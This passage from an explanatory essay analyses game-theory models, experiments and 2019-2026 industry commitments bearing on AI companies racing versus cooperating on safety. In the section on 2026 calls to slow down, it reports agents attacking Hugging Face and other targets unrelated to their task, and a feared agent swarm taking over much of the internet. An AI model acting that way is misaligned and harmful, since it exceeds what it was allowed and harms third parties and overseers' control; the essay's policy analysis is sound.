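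Joint research can make safety cheaper. If a shared testing method saves a careful company 2, whatever its rival does, then a rises from 8 to 10 and b rises from 0 to 2. The trust threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third, a bigger drop than either change would produce alone. Companies that work together also see what their rivals are working on, which can raise trust. Askell and colleagues suggest topics useful to everyone, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, and defences against fake audio and video. In 2019 there was little active collaboration between AI companies. Their research is hard to separate from their product plans, some systems are too risky to share, and teams in different countries face barriers of language and distance. Joint projects must also comply with competition law.

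Openness mainly raises p, but it can also change the payoffs. A company has less to gain by cutting corners if others will notice, and less to fear from a careless rival if it learns of the carelessness early enough to respond. Askell and colleagues point to negotiations over autonomous weapons, where some parties have refused to accept strict rules because they could not check whether others were following them. They think companies should keep some things private, because some code is commercially sensitive and publishing private data or easily misused systems would do harm. They would also rather companies opened up gradually. If two companies each let outsiders inspect one project before moving on to the next, neither can gain much by backing out at any one stage. The 2020 report covers the tools for this.

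Incentives for high standards could improve all five factors at once. Rewarding every careful company raises a and b, and fining every careless one lowers c and d. Customers already have the same effects when they pay more for safe products and avoid unsafe ones. A regulator can go further and ban careless development.

A reader of the 2019 paper wondered why there are not more prizes for coordination between organisations. A prize could reward joint research, or the platforms and conferences that make it possible. The reader guessed that donors may gain too little from giving prizes, or may dislike paying for work already done without knowing whether the prize will encourage more. In the Stag Hunt example, a prize of 2 that companies can win only by working together raises a and lowers the threshold to one-half. A prize of 2 for any company that meets a high standard raises both a and b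 and lowers the threshold to one-third, but it would cost the donor more if only one company cooperated.

Companies may want to pay for some of this themselves. In the example, mutual cooperation is worth 4 more to each of them than mutual defection. If a scheme raised the chance of mutual cooperation from 50% to 75%, and the alternative was mutual defection, each company should be willing to pay up to 1 for it. A company can also reassure others by binding itself. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Such a promise from its closest rival would give a cautious leader less reason to rush. But OpenAI did not say how it would decide whether a project qualified, so other companies could not rely much on the promise.

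### Sharing the prize

Companies can also agree to make winning less valuable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the prize matters. Gan models three AI labs racing through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power labs may spend on making AI more capable, chosen to serve their joint interest, would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap between these two risks if the labs still ignore the danger they create for one another. It closes 69% if racing carries a 25% risk instead. It also closes less of the gap if the labs already take that danger into account. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates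 of the real danger.

Gan's model raises two difficulties for the 2019 argument. First, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Second, more safety work is not enough on its own. In the model, if every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, so companies could all cooperate in the 2019 sense and still move far too fast.

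Askell and colleagues note that an agreement to share the winnings could make collective action problems less severe. They cite the windfall clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, define it in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) as an early commitment by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits they might eventually make. In a talk of the same name, O'Keefe traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The clause was mainly meant to spread the wealth from AI and support people who lose their jobs, and its effect on competition was secondary.

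*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report that OpenAI helped to fund, sketches how much a company might owe based on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rate rises with each additional slice of profit, as in a progressive income tax.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of this slice that the company donates |
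|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them. No company in history had reached the 20% rate when the report came out. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. The promise is therefore cheap to make. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 on. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but allowing for the long wait and the low odds, the expected cost of signing in 2019 was about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

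If only a company that leaves its rivals far behind can earn a windfall, a windfall clause mainly lowers c in the payoff table. A clause that took the same share of every payoff would shrink all four together and leave the trust threshold unchanged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where c is 10 and a is 8, the clause would have to take more than a fifth of the lone winner's profits before any amount of trust could make cooperation worthwhile. At the rates in the table, it takes that much only when profits exceed about 10% of gross world product. A clause that costs companies little to sign may therefore be too weak to slow them down.

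Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a much stronger version. They start from the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader takes more risks when its lead is small and losing would hurt more. If the leader is only slightly ahead (0.1 on the model's scale) and considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, it invests so little in safety that the chance of avoiding a disaster is just 20%. If everyone pledges five-sixths of the prize to good causes, and the companies value donated money at 80% of what they would get from keeping it, winning matters much less and the leader makes its system completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83 of the full prize, because it now gets a smaller prize for certain instead of a 20% chance of the whole. Bova and colleagues find that the more dangerous the race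 is, the more companies usually stand to gain by joining.

This result depends heavily on how much companies care about the causes that receive the money. If they considered a donation as bad as a disaster, the pledge would not make them any safer. The windfall clause therefore does poorly under the 2019 paper's simplifying assumption that companies care only about profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give selfish reasons to sign, such as goodwill among customers, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize or heavily tax the profits. These might persuade a company to sign, but they would not make it care less about winning.

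Paying the loser directly avoids this problem. In Tan's model, the company that deploys second receives a share of the prize, and Tan calculates how large that share must be to stop the companies from deploying earlier than would be best for them jointly. With an investment of 100, a catastrophe that would cost each company 1,000 and a 90% chance that the system is safe, the second company must get a third of the prize. The required share rises towards one-half as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan also thinks that prize-sharing should accompany openness, because a company that learns its rival is about to win everything may rush out an unsafe system, and a guaranteed share would give it less reason to do so.

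A company's decision to sign a windfall clause depends on what its rivals do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors will prefer companies that have not signed, because those companies can offer higher returns, and that less scrupulous companies may then win the race. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause should take effect only when every competitor has signed. A company that signed alone would then lose nothing, so it would not need to trust anyone before signing. But a single refusal would stop the clause from taking effect.

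Companies would also have to believe that the winner would pay. By the time it owed anything substantial, it would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might be able to defeat legal challenges or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and giving the organisations that distribute the money a stake in the company. They also suggest giving these organisations access to any AI system that would help the company beat them in court.

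## Do other models, experiments and industries support the argument?

The payoff table in the 2019 paper gives a company only two choices, careful or careless. Askell and colleagues took the "race to the bottom" from a model that lets each team choose how careful to be, which makes it possible to calculate the chance of a disaster. That model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

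The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1, the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success instead of the zero it gets if the leader wins. So the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4, where the runner-up cannot overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

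The overall risk is the average over all possible capabilities. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2, which means the capability gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
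| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

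Information tends to make the race more dangerous, and the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that does not know where it stands picks one level of caution for every situation, whereas a team that knows it is in a close race cuts its safety sharply. If teams know their own capabilities, it can sometimes help if they also know their rivals'. For example, when enmity and µ are both 0.5, two teams that know both capabilities run a 67% risk of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own.

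This is awkward for the 2019 paper, which recommends openness. Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that Armstrong's team compared different levels of information, but they do not discuss the result. But the information in Armstrong's model concerns how strong each team is, while Askell and colleagues mainly want companies to show how careful they are. Teams in the model already work out correctly how careful their rivals will be, so evidence about conduct could not help them. In practice, it may be hard for a lab to show how careful it is without also revealing how strong it is, since a visitor who comes to see its safety tests may also learn how good its next AI system is.

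### When rivals know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, although research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption in a model of two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. The state that performs better is more likely to win, especially when the "decisiveness" of the race is high. A state that is ahead by 0.5, for example, has a 62% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 99% chance at 10.

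Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so a race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The objection to openness therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

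It is hard to judge where AI companies fall on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a variation on an existing one, as many new language models are. But the leading company has changed several times since 2023, so a lead does not seem to guarantee much. There is also a newer argument for openness. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In the model, the firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities.

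Another result from Emery-Xu and colleagues may matter more for AI, because companies that come second in AI usually release their models anyway. In the basic model, only the winner deploys the technology. If the loser's choices also affect safety, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears the full disadvantage of its own caution while the benefit depends on both.

### When safety research makes rivals bolder

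Joint safety research was one of the four strategies in the 2019 paper, on the reasoning that making safety easier to achieve makes cooperation more attractive. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how joint safety research could backfire. Its model also has two states, each of which can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better.

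Suppose a state has a cautious version of a weapon with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a more powerful version with a 40% chance. It uses the cautious one. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 10%, and the state decides that the advantage is now worth the risk and switches. The technology is safer, but the chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 10%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It occurs when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, and it disappears once those technologies are safe enough. If bitter rivals are already using the powerful version, making it safer reduces the danger.

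A company that was responsible in the 2019 sense would avoid this trap, because it would keep the risk at a level most people find tolerable, whatever the advantage. The result applies to companies that weigh risk against advantage, which are the companies whose incentives Askell and colleagues analyse. It suggests Askell and colleagues were too quick to assume that shared safety research would do little harm. Research that makes today's systems safer carries less of this risk than research that makes a previously unacceptable system look acceptable.

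Stafford and colleagues also qualify the idea that close races are the most dangerous, which Askell and colleagues took from Armstrong's team. In Stafford's model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not cut corners to get ahead. A fairly capable state that is behind a bitter rival may do so, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up. Holding back a strong and hostile competitor could therefore make a race more dangerous.

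A leader may instead be able to trade with such a competitor. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both states gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is the right size.

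### Promises that rivals can enforce

All these models assume that each competitor calculates its best strategy. Evolutionary models instead assume that companies copy strategies that have worked for others and occasionally try something new. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use one to study whether safety promises can work, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

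Companies in the model meet in pairs and race for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper than safe development and, in the main example, 1.5 times as fast, but the winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. What happens without promises or punishment depends on the chance of disaster:

- Below 33%, companies develop unsafely and earn more on average than they would if all were safe.
- Between 33% and 78%, they develop unsafely although they would earn more if all were safe. This is the collective action problem.
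- Above 78%, they develop safely without any help.

Punishing every unsafe company can solve the problem when the risk is intermediate, but it also stops companies from taking low risks, which pay off for them. A regulator would need to know the danger in advance to punish only when it should. Han and colleagues therefore let companies decide whether to promise to be safe. Punishment slows down companies that break their promise, and companies that never promised are not punished. In simulations, this leads to mostly safe development when the risk is high or intermediate and leaves companies free to take low risks.

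The scheme works partly because the companies that punish cheats also refuse to hold back for any company that has not promised to be safe, so a company cannot benefit from their caution by staying outside. The punishment must also hurt the cheat much more than the punisher. Otherwise, some companies promise to be safe and then break their word. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

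Han and colleagues' case against blanket penalties is weaker than it looks because a disaster in their model hurts only the company that took the risk. They can therefore call unsafe development collectively preferable whenever it benefits the companies. The model leaves out harm to pedestrians, patients and other third parties, which worried Askell's team. Few people would call a penalty over-regulation if a 30% chance of disaster included harm to the public.

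According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of mathematical models of society, most models of AI development assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all market. Real development need not follow either pattern, particularly if companies share safety benchmarks or test one another's systems. The models agree that large prizes and hostile rivals encourage risk-taking, but this agreement calls for caution because it results partly from their similar assumptions.

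### What people do in a laboratory race

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each represented a company and played against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

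The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But Unsafe choices gave the winner a chance of losing all their earnings. A winner who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time had half that chance.

The two more dangerous versions are collective action problems. In a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe average about 27 units each in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the 10% group they average 61, so always choosing Unsafe is slightly better for both.

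Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. More than half the choices were Unsafe even in the 90% group, which fits the 2019 argument. But the researchers had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and participants were not. Scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict participants' choices either.

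Fernández Domingos and Han also found that among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This reaction would drive a race to the bottom. However, the type of analysis they had planned in advance gave odds only 1.3 times as high, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is also fragile, because falling behind made players significantly more likely to choose Unsafe in only some versions of the analysis.

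Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A comparison group that faced the same dangers without a rival would help. A version in which a disaster hurts bystanders would also be useful, since people might be more or less careful with other people's money than with their own.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Google Gemini models. Humans chose it 56% of the time and played in more varied ways than any single model.

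Two small OpenAI models also played in groups of three, four and five. Armstrong's model suggests that risk should increase with group size, but neither OpenAI model showed a steady trend. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with group size, so this is weak evidence either way.

Pham and colleagues also doubt that models always understand the game. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling models that the head of the company was very fond of risk, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Such results are poor evidence about companies, because a manager's attitude to risk does not change when someone describes it differently.

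### Does talk of a race create one?

Describing AI development as a race may still influence managers by lowering their trust in competitors. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* as part of a literature warning that the rhetoric of a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. In the Stag Hunt example, a fall in trust from 70% to 60% crosses the threshold and makes a company defect. A few speeches about ruthless competitors could cause such a fall and start a race between two companies that would otherwise both have been careful.

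The objection could apply to the 2019 paper, since it explains why rivals might cut corners. Askell and colleagues do not cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, but they share their worry about hostile talk. Their answer is to correct exaggerated beliefs about conflict while still explaining the incentives.

Gentler language could help companies in a Stag Hunt, where each wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where keeping quiet about the problem would only delay a penalty that might solve it. None of these studies measured how strongly race talk affects people. The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment all read that they were competing for "technological supremacy". A direct test would give another group the same payoffs with neutral instructions.

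### Nuclear power and chemicals

The 2019 paper also points to industries that have tried to solve such problems themselves. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to inspect them and help them share good practices. Responsible Care is a self-regulation programme in the American chemical industry. Askell and colleagues report that INPO has the better reputation, and that the success of self-regulation varies widely between industries.

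The paper suggests that the difference may be due to regulatory backing. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties. The paper cites King and Lenox's research on Responsible Care for the view that self-regulation may need such penalties to succeed.

The payoff table helps to explain why. A company that joins an industry body for its reputation and then quietly ignores the rules gets the benefits of membership without the burden of following them. Cheats of this kind appear in Han and colleagues' model when punishment is too weak. Rival companies may also be reluctant to punish one another, because it takes effort and may provoke retaliation. A regulator does not compete with the companies it punishes, so it can impose heavy penalties for cheating without putting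 itself at a disadvantage.

Two cases cannot settle the matter, and the industries differ in other ways. Most American power companies had local monopolies when INPO began, so they had little to gain by overtaking one another. They also shared a reputation, whereas chemical companies make thousands of different products and can distance themselves more easily from a rival's mistake. In the 2019 paper's terms, nuclear operators had a low advantage and a large shared downside even before the regulator got involved. AI companies share some of the downside, but they compete much harder for customers.

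Companies sometimes regulate themselves to head off stricter laws, and regulators can deliberately encourage this, a practice scholars call meta-regulation. The threat of stricter laws gives AI companies a reason to set up a body like INPO, but it would be harder to copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator behind INPO. The Commission already licensed reactors and knew what a safe one looked like. The 2019 paper expressed doubt that anyone, including the companies, could yet measure the risks of an AI system well enough to do the same.

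## Have rival companies cooperated on safety, and does competition law allow it?

Unlike nuclear operators, whose promises to one another were backed by a federal regulator, AI companies have mostly made promises that no outsider could enforce. The boldest, which the 2019 paper quotes, is the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. OpenAI explained that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival project succeeding within two years.

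OpenAI has to judge a rival's odds, values and caution for itself, and it has a stake in the answer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the general problem that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A company that thinks this way will never find a rival that qualifies. OpenAI also has more to lose by keeping the promise than it did in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, because it now has investors and a large business to protect. Anthropic's lead among business customers in 2026 did not meet the Charter's condition, which concerns AGI and not sales, and the two companies went on competing.

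### Promises made together

Rivals have also made more modest promises together. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which they share safety work. That month the White House published voluntary commitments from seven companies, including these four. The seven agreed, among other things, to test models before release with help from outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

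Researchers have since graded both sets of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a scoring guide and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores don't measure how often companies broke their promises. They do show how little a rival could learn about whether companies kept them, and according to the 2019 paper, trust depends on being able to learn this.

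Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after Seoul against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from every framework would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the plans, and a company that publishes a poor framework has still kept its Seoul promise to publish one. Askell and colleagues foresaw this problem, warning that safety agreements might be too vague for anyone to tell when a company had broken one.

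The companies have also done some work together. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, describes two cases in comments to regulators. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models, but only those already available to the public. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies an advanced model by training another on its outputs. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another.

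Neither case required the companies to give up much. Copying hurts all three, so each gains by helping to stop it, whatever it thinks of the others. Joint testing is closer to what Askell and colleagues had in mind, but testing a released model finds flaws only after customers are exposed to them. Testing a rival's unreleased model would be more useful, but it would reveal the rival's next product.

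### Signs of racing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be true, but a competitor sees only the shorter time and may cut its own testing in response, even if OpenAI's testers found just as many flaws.

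The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Under the revision, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

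Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead.

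Critics can fairly read these clauses as permission to race, but when companies can respond quickly, the clauses also make it less risky to be careful first and less rewarding to exploit a careful rival. A careful company with a careless rival gets *b*, and the clause allows it to move to *d* once it notices. In the Stag Hunt example, with a = 8, b = 0, c = 6 and d = 4, suppose each company can respond halfway through the life of a product. Being careful alone is then worth 2 instead of 0, and exploiting a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 6. The trust threshold therefore falls from two-thirds to two-fifths.

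The calculation leaves out the public, which goes from facing one careless developer to facing two. It also assumes that each company knows what the other is doing, when a false rumour about one lab could lead several to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival prevents a complete collapse, but OpenAI's minimum still drops whenever the least careful company cuts its safeguards.

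The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that it expected the company would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in a Stag Hunt would make this offer because it prefers mutual caution but does not want to be careful alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the offer would be insincere, because a company would earn most by breaking its own pause once it had confirmed that its rivals had paused. An outsider cannot tell from the statement which game Anthropic thinks it is playing.

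### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the competing companies addressed the problem together in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,171 signatories, including Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

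Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The letter asked for the option to slow down, not for any company to do so, which made it easier to sign and committed nobody to anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In the 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues had valued the Asilomar AI Principles for the same reason.

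On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a swarm with better skills and equally bad aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He stressed that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

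His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic's commitment to the first step fits the 2019 advice well. The company risks some embarrassment but gives up little of its lead, and evidence about its conduct may lead its rivals to trust it more. Limiting the rate of progress is much harder because it threatens each company's main source of profit.

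In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks, called on all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei's explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a sustained way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He argues that today's models would let them use an extra year or two productively. Both explanations could be true. If Amodei's matters more, companies may now cooperate because the benefit of a pause is larger, but if Felstead's does, they will still need a way to check on one another.

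*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies supported the call within two days, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business. On 15 September OpenAI disclosed that it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Public support raises trust a little, but none of this showed that any company had slowed down.

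### Who gains from a slower race?

Critics replied that Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei wrote. It had just finished two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, amid talk of a market worth $30 trillion. A rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve their ranking, so the leader has the most to gain from it.

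The payoff table treats the two companies as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for this objection. The leader's *a* includes the benefit of staying ahead, while the runner-up's includes the disadvantage of staying behind. Altman and Musk's support for the plan is some evidence that companies not in first place also expected to gain. But both run established companies, and others outside the agreement might lose. A startup with little money may need to move quickly to have any chance, and customers would wait longer for better models.

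Amodei complained in September that people accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules for its own benefit, whenever it asked for regulation. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies' incentives alone make the suspicion reasonable, but a rule can be good even if a company profits from it, and INPO's inspections presumably suited the nuclear operators too.

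In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would bind every frontier company. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

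The essay also defends Anthropic's older strategy, the "race to the top", in which a company gains an advantage by behaving responsibly and rivals copy it. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Askell and colleagues recommended this kind of incentive. It raises both *a* and *b*, because careful companies can hire more easily whatever their rivals do. The evidence is one executive's recollection, and he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic's proposal of binding speed limits suggests that rewards for good conduct had not been enough.

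His international step raises a separate difficulty, because no court can enforce agreements between governments. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues note that states rely mostly on reciprocity: a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to do the same. They list four conditions that help such agreements last: it is clear which weapons are forbidden, the weapons seem more horrible than useful, states can check on one another, and the agreement needs few states to work. A limit on the rate of AI progress probably meets the last condition, since few countries can build frontier models. It does badly on the others. Progress has no obvious dividing line, and the technology is enormously useful. Amodei welcomed an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China as a start.

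### Why safety is a weak defence

Competition (antitrust) law is a serious obstacle to agreements between companies. Brundage and colleagues covered it in a short appendix in 2020 because even a collaboration to make claims verifiable brings competitors together. They focused mainly on the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts have long read this to mean unreasonable restraints, and they judge reasonableness mainly by the effect on consumers. Some kinds of agreement are so reliably harmful that courts condemn them *per se*, without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output, rig bids or divide up a market. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which considers the business, its condition before and after the restraint,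 the restraint's history and its net effect on competition.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows that an appeal to safety may achieve little even under the rule of reason. The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a court could not accept the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Brundage and colleagues report that courts have consistently rejected defences based on safety or other public goals.

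Like Askell and colleagues in the 2019 paper, the engineers argued that competition makes companies cut corners and that this harms the public. The engineers banned one form of competition altogether and did little to show that their members' buildings would be safer, whereas Askell and colleagues want companies to compete freely on everything except the level of safety. But a judge who followed the 1978 ruling would not consider how strong the evidence was for a race to the bottom.

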